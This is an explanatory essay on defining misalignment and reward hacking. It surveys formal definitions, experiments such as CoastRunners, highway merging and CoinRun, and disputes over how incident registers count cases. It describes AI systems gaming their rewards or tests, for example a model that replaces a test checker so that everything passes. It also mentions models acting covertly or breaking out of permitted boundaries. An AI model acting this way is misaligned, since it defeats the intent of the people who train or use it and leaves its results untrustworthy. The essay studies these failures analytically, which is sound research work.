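# Defining misalignment and reward hacking: one definition or a family of overlapping cases

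## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use the terms misalignment and reward hacking for systems that do something other than what people wanted. Misalignment, the broader term, means a mismatch between a system's goals or behaviour and the intentions, interests or values of some group of people. Reward hacking happens when a system scores well on a measure of success without achieving what the people who chose the measure intended. Neither term has an agreed definition, and researchers apply both to quite different kinds of behaviour.

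OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a much-cited case in which an agent was trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after being hit, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit them again while catching fire and ramming other boats. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players.

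*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for programs that try to spot reward hacking, gives a representative example in which a language model has to solve an arithmetic puzzle and can access the file of tests that checks its answer. The model replaces the checking function with one that passes everything. *RH-Detect* also gives a much milder example, in which a model writes a letter of recommendation that will be scored partly on how many positive words it contains, and pads the letter with superlatives.

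The game counted the boat's points correctly, and the agent had no written instructions to disobey. The puzzle-solving model had a stated task and disabled the only thing that would have shown that the task was not done. The letter-writer broke nothing, and plenty of human referees write the same way. What makes these one kind of thing? Quan and colleagues use the term broadly, for "behavior that satisfies an evaluation signal without fulfilling the intended task", and all three cases fit. But cases can fit the same description without being one kind of thing. The speaker in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, starts with the same boat example and says that with reward hacking "you kind of know it when you see it", but that a formal definition is hard to give.

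### Policy, return, and two kinds of reward

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training a system by trial and error. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, explain it with a home-cleaning robot. The robot gets a positive number, a reward, for moving a mug closer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it. Training adjusts the robot's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, so as to raise the total reward that it can expect to collect. That expected total is the policy's return. If r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps, the return of a policy π is

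J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …],

where E stands for the average over everything that chance might bring. (Many systems also count later rewards for less than earlier ones, which changes nothing here.)

A designer has to decide what earns the reward. Suppose the owner wants a house with everything in its proper place, but the robot has only a camera, so the designer rewards it for reducing visible clutter. Dharna and colleagues point out that such a robot could learn to hide things in the wrong cupboards and under tables. As an invented example, suppose ten objects lie about the living room, and the robot gets one point for each object that disappears from view within ten minutes. In that time, a policy of carrying objects to their proper places deals with four of them, for a return of 4, while a policy of pushing them under the sofa deals with all ten, for a return of 10. Training will therefore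 favour pushing them under the sofa.

In this example, visible clutter is the proxy reward, the measure that a system is trained or scored on as a stand-in for what people want. The true reward is an idealised measure of what people want, here the number of objects in their proper places. The two policies earn 4 and 0 on the true reward, which reverses their order under the proxy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) bases the first formal definition of reward hacking on this contrast between proxy and true reward. The next section discusses that definition.

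The true reward is a theoretical convenience. Nobody had a function that computed how well the boat had raced. If the designers had had a usable one, they could have trained on it. OpenAI had an informal idea of the goal and wrongly assumed that the game's score would reflect it.

Language models complicate the definition because they can be scored in ways that play no part in their training. Developers first train them to imitate enormous amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning to reward skills such as mathematics and coding. Once a model is finished, a user might ask it for a program and supply some tests. Those tests measure success, but they provide no reward and don't change the model's policy. If the model cheats on them, it is exploiting a proxy, though perhaps not one it was ever trained on. Quan and colleagues count such behaviour as reward hacking and note that other researchers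 call it "evaluation gaming".

### Where the two terms came from

This worry predates both terms. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener started from checkers programs that learned to beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice. He then imagined a machine that learned to direct a war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. Similarly, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he realized he should have stopped it. Wiener wrote that people who use machines too fast for them to interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put in is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Later definitions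 of reward hacking generally leave out the condition about speed.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, includes a section on reward hacking in its list of research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by machine-learning systems. The list sorts problems by where the process went wrong: the designer wrote down the wrong objective, the right objective was too impractical to check often, or the system learned badly from a correct objective. Reward hacking belongs to the first group. It arises when an objective has a clever, easy solution that formally maximises it but defeats the designer's intent. The adjacent problem in the list is the "negative side effect", such as a robot knocking over a vase because its reward concerns only the box it has to move.

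The examples in that section already resemble both opening cases. A cleaning robot, rewarded for using up cleaning supplies because more cleaning normally uses more of them, pours bleach down the drain, which is close to the boat case. An agent that plays a board game tampers with the sensor that counts its score, which is close to the replaced checker. The paper uses an older name for this, "wireheading". Amodei and colleagues deliberately presented reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading, so "reward hacking" included tampering from the start.

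The term "specification gaming" largely overlaps with "reward hacking". Google DeepMind (2020) used the boat race to illustrate it and diagnosed the problem more specifically than OpenAI did. It said the points for targets were a shaping reward, which is an extra reward for partial progress, and that they changed which policy was best. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has put the boat race in the same category as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

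Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, date the noun phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, in work on keeping very capable future systems from escaping human control. Over the next few years, academic and industry researchers began using it for other things. Jha and colleagues distinguish three ideals that now share the name, each with its own sense of "misaligned". For people concerned with reliability at a task, a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of fully competent ones, so a chatbot that invents facts qualifies. For people concerned with social effects, a system is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society, even when it works as its designers wanted. For people concerned with takeover, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the world. Progress on one ideal can set back another. For example, a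 model that invents fewer facts is more reliable, but also more capable of outwitting its overseers if its goals are bad.

### How a general word can hold its instances together

Philosophers have several accounts of what might unite the things a word names. The accounts lead to different expectations about what a search for a definition will find.

A classical definition lists conditions that every instance meets and that nothing else meets in full. For example, a triangle is a closed plane figure with three straight sides. Such a definition is easy to test because a single counterexample refutes it. The counterexample can be a clear instance that fails one condition or a clear non-instance that meets them all. If "reward hacking" has a classical definition, the boat, the replaced checker and the padded letter must share a set of features that ordinary mistakes and successes lack.

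Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), doubted that every useful word works this way. His example was "game". Board games, card games, ball games and a child throwing a ball at a wall resemble one another, but winning, competition and skill are each absent from some of them. He compared this to a family in which some members share a build, others a walk and others an eye colour. On this account, known as family resemblance, overlapping similarities link the instances of a word, which need not all share any one feature. Two instances may have little in common and be linked mainly through intermediate cases.

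A robin typically has a red breast, a certain song and eggs of a certain colour, but an albino robin is still a robin. Common descent and interbreeding keep these features together. Philosophers of science, most prominently Richard Boyd, have proposed that many scientific kinds are property clusters like this one, which are groups of features that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. As with family resemblance, no single feature is required, but the mechanism gives us a reason to predict one feature from another, such as the song from the red breast.

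Some words have several unrelated meanings. "Bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money, and nobody looks for a definition that covers both. Other words, which linguists call polysemous, have related meanings. "Newspaper", for example, can mean a company or a bundle of paper. Jha and colleagues describe "AI alignment" as polysemous. The LessWrong post *confusion around the term reward hacking* raises a similar problem with "reward hacking" and separates two phenomena. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces unwanted behaviour that scores well. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task given in its instructions. According to the post, the two often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

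Unlike all of these, explication changes a word's meaning instead of describing it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term for replacing a vague everyday concept with a precise one chosen for a purpose. Zoologists did this when they adopted a concept of "fish" that excludes whales, even though whales live in the sea and look like fish. An explication should stay fairly close to the old use, but it can depart from it, so the fact that someone has always called whales fish doesn't refute the zoologists' concept. An explication is judged by how well the new concept serves its purpose, so the same word might need two explications for two purposes.

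### What depends on the answer

Counts of incidents depend directly on the definition used. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. They exclude hypothetical risks and routine inconvenience. The database still includes the boat race. Its entry, *Incident 65*, lists OpenAI as the developer, the deployer and the harmed party, although OpenAI had called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game. An automatic classifier has also tagged the entry as an AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". It is hard to see what harm the entry records, and an editor who applied the current guide strictly would probably reject it.

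A count based on conduct gives a very different result. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems acting covertly or against the wishes of their users or developers. Either kind of conduct qualified, even if it caused no harm. The search found 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, and the paper argues that databases built from news stories under-represent such cases. A language model scored each post from 0 to 9, and posts needed at least a 5, which allows for partial evidence or fairly minor behaviour. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so raising the threshold by one point would have left 182. Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, reported in August 2026 that most incidents recorded by the Loss of Control Observatory, a monitoring project, had led to no significant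 real-world harm. A register of serious harm and a register of misaligned conduct could therefore both be accurate and still give different impressions of whether the problem is large.

Sources define "incident" differently. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses it only for events that cause actual harm and calls potentially harmful events "hazards". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents, and notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025.

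Labels on benchmarks raise the same difficulty. Quan and colleagues sort their collection of behaviours into six categories: gaming output style, sycophancy, gaming evaluations, exploiting the environment, reward tampering and deception. Training or testing a detector on the collection combines all six. A good overall score is evidence of how the detector will do on an unfamiliar example if the categories form one kind, but if the label is ambiguous, the score is an average over different skills.

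How terms are defined can also affect safety assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* rates several 2026 incidents, in which AI models broke out of their permitted boundaries and acted on real systems, at Level 2 on the institute's scale for loss of control. It bases the rating on the behaviours it identifies in them, including deception, scheming and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Someone who defined those terms more strictly could give the same incidents a lower rating.

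A mistake about whether these cases are all of one kind could do the most harm when designers choose remedies. Amodei and colleagues answered the objection that instances of reward hacking have little in common, and that designers should simply choose better objectives one at a time, by arguing that the instances spring from general causes worth attacking, such as a system's inability to observe its goal fully. Their own list of remedies is more piecemeal than this suggests. Capping the reward may stop a system from chasing rare, enormous payoffs, but it does nothing about a cleaning robot that closes its eyes so as to see no dirt. Walling off the scoring program would protect the puzzle checker but would not have stopped the boat agent, which left the scoring program alone. OpenAI suggested that the boat agent might learn from recordings of human players, nearly all of whom try to finish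 the course, but this remedy needs examples of people doing the task properly, which a designer may not have. The LessWrong post states outright that misspecified-reward exploitation and task gaming "require distinct interventions".

### Six questions to ask of every case

The cases in the following sections come from video games, laboratory experiments, deployed products and one real intrusion into a company's computers, and the people who described them were interested in different things. Asking the same questions about each case makes them easier to compare, though some of the answers are unknown.

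1. Did a measure differ from what was wanted? For the tidying robot, visible clutter and a tidy house came apart. In other cases the measure was sound and the trouble lay elsewhere.

2. Did developers train the system on that measure? The boat agent learned from the score that it exploited. A language model may cheat on a test that it meets for the first time.

3. Did the system act competently? A robot that drops a mug because its gripper slips has failed at its task. A robot that packs ten objects neatly under a sofa has succeeded at something, and the skill is part of what makes the case look like hacking rather than error.

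4. Did the system represent its conduct as unwanted? Some language models write out their reasoning before they act, and the text sometimes includes a remark that the user would not approve. A game agent with nothing but a score to go on gives no sign of having any such representation.

5. Did the system interfere with the measuring? Replacing the checker did. Hiding objects from a camera is a borderline case, since the camera goes on working and reports correctly what is in front of it.

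6. Did anyone come to harm? The answer decides whether most incident registers would record the case. It also needs a decision about whose harm counts, since a system can serve its developer exactly as intended while other people bear the cost.

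## A boat-racing agent and a traffic controller

OpenAI published the CoastRunners result in December 2016. It had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The circling agent sometimes went the wrong way along the track, yet OpenAI reported that it scored higher than human players and higher than was possible by completing the course in the normal way.

The comparison with a normal race is more informative because it shows that the agent had not just failed to learn the game. If a perfect race had scored higher than circling, better training might have fixed the behavior. Because it did not, better training would probably have produced a boat that circled more efficiently.

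Google DeepMind points out that a shaping reward can change which policy is best if it is not "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme, the designer gives every state a number, its potential, which for a boat might be the distance covered along the course. The reward is the change in potential, so the agent gains reward when it moves forward and loses it when it moves back. A boat that goes round in a circle therefore gains nothing overall, leaving aside any discounting of later rewards. In CoastRunners, the targets came back after each hit and the agent kept its points, so it could keep adding to its score by circling.

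This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. People now apply the term to any measure that stops tracking its goal when someone optimises it. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look selective and rise in the rankings. But the law describes only a tendency, so a designer can't use it to determine which proxies will fail, or how badly a proxy has to fail before the failure should be called hacking.

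### Hackable pairs of rewards

Circling beats racing on points, and racing beats circling on what OpenAI wanted. Skalse and colleagues built their definition on this kind of reversal. Write J₁(π) for the return of a policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its return under another. The pair of reward functions is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

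J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of proxy and true reward functions is unhackable if no change from one policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return J₁ and lowers the true return J₂. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may give equal returns to two policies that differ in true return.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the designer rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning just the attic then earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the designer rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, provided that the robot doesn't choose at random whether to clean a room.

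The omission is no longer harmless if the robot can act randomly. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has an expected reward of 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward. A robot that cleans only the attic gets 1 under both. The proxy ranks the second robot above the first and the true reward reverses that order, so the pair of reward functions is hackable.

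### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues prove that randomising has this effect in general, for environments with finitely many states and actions. Their theorem covers the set of all stationary policies, which are policies whose chances of taking each action depend only on the current state. If two reward functions are unhackable on this set, then either at least one is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same return under it, or the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order. For example, doubling every reward in a non-constant function gives an equivalent function, so the pair is unhackable although neither is constant. Their abstract leaves out this second case and states that, over all stochastic policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant.

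It rests on a fact about how returns add up. A return is a sum of rewards over time, but one can also group the sum by situation. Let F(s, a) be the number of times that a policy can expect to take action a in state s, with later visits counting for less if later rewards do. These numbers are the policy's visit counts, and

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where the sum runs over every state and action. The reward function supplies the weights and the policy supplies the counts. Each policy thus becomes a point in a space with one axis for every combination of state and action, and the return is linear in the point's coordinates: equal steps in the same direction always change it by the same amount.

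Suppose that only two counts matter, targets hit and stretches of the course completed, so that each policy can be plotted as a point in a plane. The proxy gives these counts weights of 1 and 0, and the true reward gives them weights of 1 and 1. Policies with equal proxy return lie on a straight line, and policies with equal true return lie on another line with a different slope. The two lines through a given policy divide the plane around it into four wedges. Both returns rise in one wedge and fall in the opposite one. In each of the other two, one return rises and the other falls. For example, hitting one more target and completing two fewer stretches raises the proxy return by 1 and lowers the true return by 1.

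This reversal makes the pair hackable only if some available policy lies in that wedge. When all stochastic policies are available, one always does, so the pair is hackable whenever the lines differ. If a policy gives every action a nonzero probability in every state, those probabilities can shift slightly in any direction, and Skalse and colleagues prove that these small shifts move the visit counts in every direction that the environment permits.

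The lines must therefore coincide in an unhackable pair. The two returns must also rise in the same direction, because otherwise every gain on one would be a loss on the other, which is again a reversal. Since each return is linear, its lines are parallel everywhere. Agreement around one policy thus extends to all the others, so the two functions rank all policies in the same order. The argument doesn't apply to a constant reward function, which ranks all policies equal and leaves no order to reverse. With more than two counts, the lines become flat sheets of higher dimension, but the reasoning is the same.

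Limiting the search to good policies doesn't help, because the proof needs only a set that contains some policy and all its close neighbours. This is true of the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best return, and of the set that randomise only a little.

Finite sets of policies are different because small changes may not be enough to turn one policy in the set into another. For any reward function and almost any finite set, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is another reward function that is unhackable with the first, non-trivial and not equivalent to it. To find it, they gradually change the first function into its negative. The ranking of policies must change during this process, and two policies must tie before they can swap places. The function at the first tie gives equal value to some policies that the original ranked differently, but it doesn't reverse any of the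 original rankings. Robots that always or never clean a given room form a finite set, which is why leaving out the kitchen did no harm until the coin was introduced.

The "almost" comes from a correction in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). The original statement required only two policies with different visit counts. But if the set contains just two policies, a new reward function can only rank them in the old order (equivalent), rank them in the opposite order (hackable) or tie them (trivial). The result holds if the visit counts do not all lie on a single line.

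The result guarantees that an unhackable proxy exists, but a designer who cannot write down the true reward cannot tell which proxy that is. The result also applies only to finite sets of policies, whereas training a neural network searches a continuous range.

The CoastRunners score and the aim of racing well form a hackable pair, as do nearly every other proxy and goal. This pair would have been hackable even if the agent had gone on to win every race. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable pair is far from certain to produce hacking. They also worry that the definition is symmetric, so a policy with low proxy return and high true return is enough to make a pair hackable, although training on the proxy may never come near that policy. Their example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change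 along the way.

### A controller that blocked the on-ramp

Experiments can test whether an agent given a flawed proxy does harm. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated a highway where cars merge from an on-ramp. Most of the cars followed a standard mathematical model of human driving. A learned policy controlled the acceleration of the rest, using their positions and speeds and those of the cars just ahead and behind. The researchers wanted to keep commutes short, but they rewarded the policy for average speed.

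Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp. The cars on the highway then never had to brake for them, so the average speed rose. But the average commute became much longer because the stopped cars were stuck on the ramp.

An invented example shows how average speed and commute time can diverge. Suppose nineteen cars slow to 50 kilometres an hour to let one car in at 40. The average speed is 49.5. If that car stops instead and the other nineteen drive at 60, the average is 57. The stopped car counts as zero in the average however long it waits, but its commute keeps getting longer.

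Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed proxies in four simulated tasks. For five of the nine, optimising the proxy lowered the true reward, and in four of those five it fell suddenly once the agent became capable enough. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated. The small and large traffic policies had the same proxy, true reward and road, so hackability cannot distinguish the two cases, which differed in the policy that training found.

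### Reward hacking as a correlation that breaks down

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, considered the traffic controller and proposed a definition based on the resulting policy. They wanted to exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies. An agent trained on the negative of the true reward will do terribly, but nobody would say it had hacked a proxy. They also wanted a threshold, because optimising a decent proxy may produce a mediocre result that few people would call hacking.

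They met both demands with a base policy, the ordinary behaviour against which one compares the optimised policy. Designers, they argue, pick a proxy because it goes along with what they want across the behaviour that they have in mind. In typical human driving, higher speeds do go with shorter commutes. So a proxy reward R̃ qualifies if it correlates positively with the true reward R over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

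r = E[ (R̃ − m̃)/σ̃ × (R − m)/σ ] > 0.

Here m̃ and m are the average proxy and true rewards under the base policy, σ̃ and σ are their standard deviations, and E averages over the base policy's visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues also call the proxy "hackable" if a policy that is optimal for it has a lower true return than the base policy. Skalse and colleagues defined "hackable" differently.

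The correlation hardly depends on situations the base policy seldom reaches. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so speed and commute time can diverge widely in that situation while remaining correlated overall. The optimised policy does reach such situations. Goodhart noticed something similar in monetary policy, where a regularity held until someone made use of it.

To see whether the definition fits cases that researchers already regard as reward hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues tried it in five environments:

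- In the traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is the total commute time with a minus sign.
- In a simulated pandemic, the policy tightens or loosens a lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the policy gives insulin. The true reward reflects the patient's health, and the proxy puts weight on saving money.
- A language model learns from a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. A small reward model serves as the proxy and a larger, more robust one as the true reward.
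- In a toy grid, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

In all five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and a policy optimised for the proxy alone earned less true reward than the base policy. That is good evidence that the definition covers familiar examples. But Laidlaw and colleagues chose environments already known for reward hacking, so the test provides little evidence about whether the definition would also include cases that don't belong.

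### Keeping the optimised policy near the base policy

The definition suggests a remedy, which is to penalise a policy for straying into situations that the base policy rarely meets. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound on what this achieves. Measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations, as in the correlation formula. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares the visit counts of the two policies after rescaling each set to add up to 1. It is zero if they match, and it grows quickly when the optimised policy often visits situations that the base policy rarely visits. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and the proxy gain is 1.8. If χ² is 4, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least a third of a standard deviation. If χ² is 9, the bound falls to −1, so the true reward might have fallen.

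Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but it usually compares action probabilities rather than visit counts. This can fail in the insulin simulator. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step has almost the same action probabilities, but the small differences accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two comparisons are the same.

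The table gives the median true return over five training runs. Higher is better, and the units differ from row to row.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Best result with a penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
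| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

On the traffic task, the policy optimised for speed alone did about 25 times worse than the base policy, and adding the penalty brought it close to the performance of a policy trained on the true reward. On the pandemic task, the penalty achieved only a fraction of the possible improvement. Penalising visit counts worked better than penalising action probabilities in all four environments where the two differ. In the pandemic and insulin environments, penalising action probabilities gave no real improvement over the base policy.

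These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each kind of penalty at the strength that gave the highest true return. A designer who lacks the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way. The theory recommends a value, but that value depends on the correlation r. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which adopts the same definition, notes that designers often derive their proxies from noisy or limited data and so cannot be sure of the exact correlation.

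### Four policies under both definitions

An invented example shows where the definitions differ. Suppose an agent can follow one of four policies, and the proxy correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base | 5 | 4 |
| P | 10 | 10 |
| Q | 12 | 6 |
| R | 14 | 0 |

Q scores 2 higher than P on the proxy but 4 lower on the true reward. This reversal alone makes the pair of rewards hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. If training ends at Q, Laidlaw and colleagues would not call the result reward hacking, because Q's true return of 6 is higher than the base policy's 4. They would if training ends at R, whose true return is 0. R also counts under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because it has the highest proxy return and the lowest true return, and so forms a reversal with every other policy.

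Hackability is a property of two reward functions and a set of policies, so whether it holds doesn't depend on training an agent. Reward hacking, as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, is something a particular optimised policy does. The two verdicts on Q are therefore compatible. The agent has improved on ordinary behaviour, but optimising the proxy has already begun to move it away from a better policy.

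Whether Q counts as reward hacking also depends on the choice of base policy. If the designer had started from a better one, with returns of 8 and 7, the same Q would count as reward hacking. The choice matters for the boat too. A boat that never finishes the course does worse than human players, nearly all of whom try to finish, but it may do no worse than an untrained agent that steers at random and presumably never finishes either. Human play seems the natural base policy, and the score probably correlates with progress in human play, since the targets lie along the route, but OpenAI published no measurement of this.

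Both definitions assume a true reward, but the experiments show that it isn't always clear what that reward is. Pan and colleagues describe an insulin policy trained on health risk alone, a proxy that leaves out the economic cost of treatment. Laidlaw and colleagues made health the true reward and put the cost into the proxy. Either choice can be defended, since patients differ in what they can afford, but behaviour that counts as a hack under one may be desired under the other. In the language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on their "true" reward because they found that a policy could hack that too, given enough optimisation.

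### How researchers have used the definitions since

The two definitions agree when applied to a method for repairing proxy rewards. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on a flawed proxy, collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a base policy, and learn a correction to the proxy. They repeat these steps for a fixed number of rounds. They prove that if a round leaves the optimised policy unchanged, then, given some strong assumptions (including error-free preferences), that policy's true return is at least as high as the base policy's. There is then no reward hacking in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues. The pair of rewards is also unhackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, but only relative to a set that contains just those two policies. In the example above, the set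 {Base, Q} contains no reversal, and the definitions disagree only when P is added. Much of their disagreement depends on which alternative policies one considers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four of the five environments, all but the language model. By the end, it matched or outperformed every competing method, including Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty, which needs a fairly good base policy to work well. Its lead on the traffic task was not statistically significant. A program with access to the true reward supplied the preferences, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with human judges.

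*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the reversal idea to agents that plan inside a learned simulator. Even when the reward is correct, an inaccurate simulator can rank two policies in the opposite order from reality. The same theorem covers wrong rewards and wrong simulators, and the result of Skalse and colleagues follows as a special case. People must therefore mean more by reward hacking than a reversal of rankings, since reversals also occur when the reward is correct. The paper also describes the yes-or-no form of the definition as restrictive, because a small and rare reversal is unlikely to matter for safety. Skalse and colleagues had already suggested ignoring reversals that lose less than some amount of true return. With a threshold of 5, choosing Q over P, which loses 4, would no longer count, but choosing R over P, which loses 10, still would.

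In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also object to the usual theoretical practice of comparing an agent with the best possible one, because this doesn't distinguish a merely imperfect agent from a harmful one. Their baseline is what would happen if nobody deployed an agent, and they call an agent detrimental if it does worse than that. The boat is not detrimental, because without an agent there would have been no race to finish. The traffic controller is detrimental if people would otherwise have driven the cars and merged as usual. To measure how harmful an agent is, they add a much lower reference value, for a world that bears no relation to what people want. An agent that falls halfway from the baseline to this value is "0.5-catastrophic". Their baseline resembles the base policy of Laidlaw and colleagues, but the designer has less freedom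 in choosing it.

Other researchers have moved away from both definitions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as occurring wherever the proxy reward for an action in some state greatly exceeds the true reward. This definition is simple but hard to defend. A proxy that multiplied every true reward by a thousand would meet it wherever the true reward is positive, even though both rewards would rank policies identically. The definition also counts gaps for actions that no policy ever takes. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) credits Skalse and colleagues with the first formal definition but then uses six categories described in words, including reward tampering and the exploitation of bugs, which suggests that the formal definition has not settled how researchers use the term.

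The correlated-proxy definition, taken literally, also doesn't cover every case that people call reward hacking. It applies to a policy optimised for the proxy, so it excludes a language model that cheats on a test it first encounters in its instructions. The six questions have nearly the same answers for the boat-racing agent and the traffic controller.

| Question | Boat | Traffic controller |
|---|---|---|
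| Did a measure differ from what was wanted? | Yes. Circling earned more points than racing. | Yes. Average speed rose while commutes grew longer. |
| Did developers train the system on that measure? | Yes. | Yes. |
| Did the system act competently? | Yes. It timed its turns to the return of the targets, despite the crashes. | Yes. Larger networks found the blockade, and smaller ones merged. |
| Did the system represent its conduct as unwanted? | There is no sign of it. The agent learned from the score alone. | There is no sign of it. The policy received only positions and speeds. |
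| Did the system interfere with the measuring? | No. The game counted the points correctly. | No. The simulator computed the speeds correctly. |
| Did anyone come to harm? | No. | No. The stranded passengers were simulated, though on a real road the delay would be a harm. |

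## A game agent with a correct reward and a wrong goal

The boat and the traffic controller both scored well on measures that left out something their designers wanted. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent with a reward that left nothing out, and it still pursued the wrong goal. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns a reward. The game comes from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which used it to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels.

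Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 automatically generated game levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and reaching it gave 10 points and ended the level. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The experiment was tiny by present standards, and each training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. It was also the first demonstration in a trained system of a failure that researchers had previously only described.

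### How often the agent missed the coin

An agent that always runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the share of coins it collects needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with one. Their trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a crude program that switched at random among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. The trained agent's skill at staying alive could easily explain the gap of less than four points. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting a proprietary remedy, but these two percentages don't depend on it.

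Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) checked the same thing in *Goal Misgeneralization* by making the coin invisible, and their agent's average reward barely changed. Langosco and colleagues' original result is a little less clear-cut, because their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. The coin may therefore have slightly influenced where the agent went.

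When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent ran past it far less often in the test, and doing so in more levels reduced the failures further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each training level, and their agent then collected coins placed anywhere.

"Running to the end" is only one description of what the agent was doing. Its network had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going right, past the spot the critic rated highest. So the actor's behaviour fits "move right", the critic's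 estimates fit "reach the wall", and neither fits "get the coin".

### What counts as goal misgeneralisation

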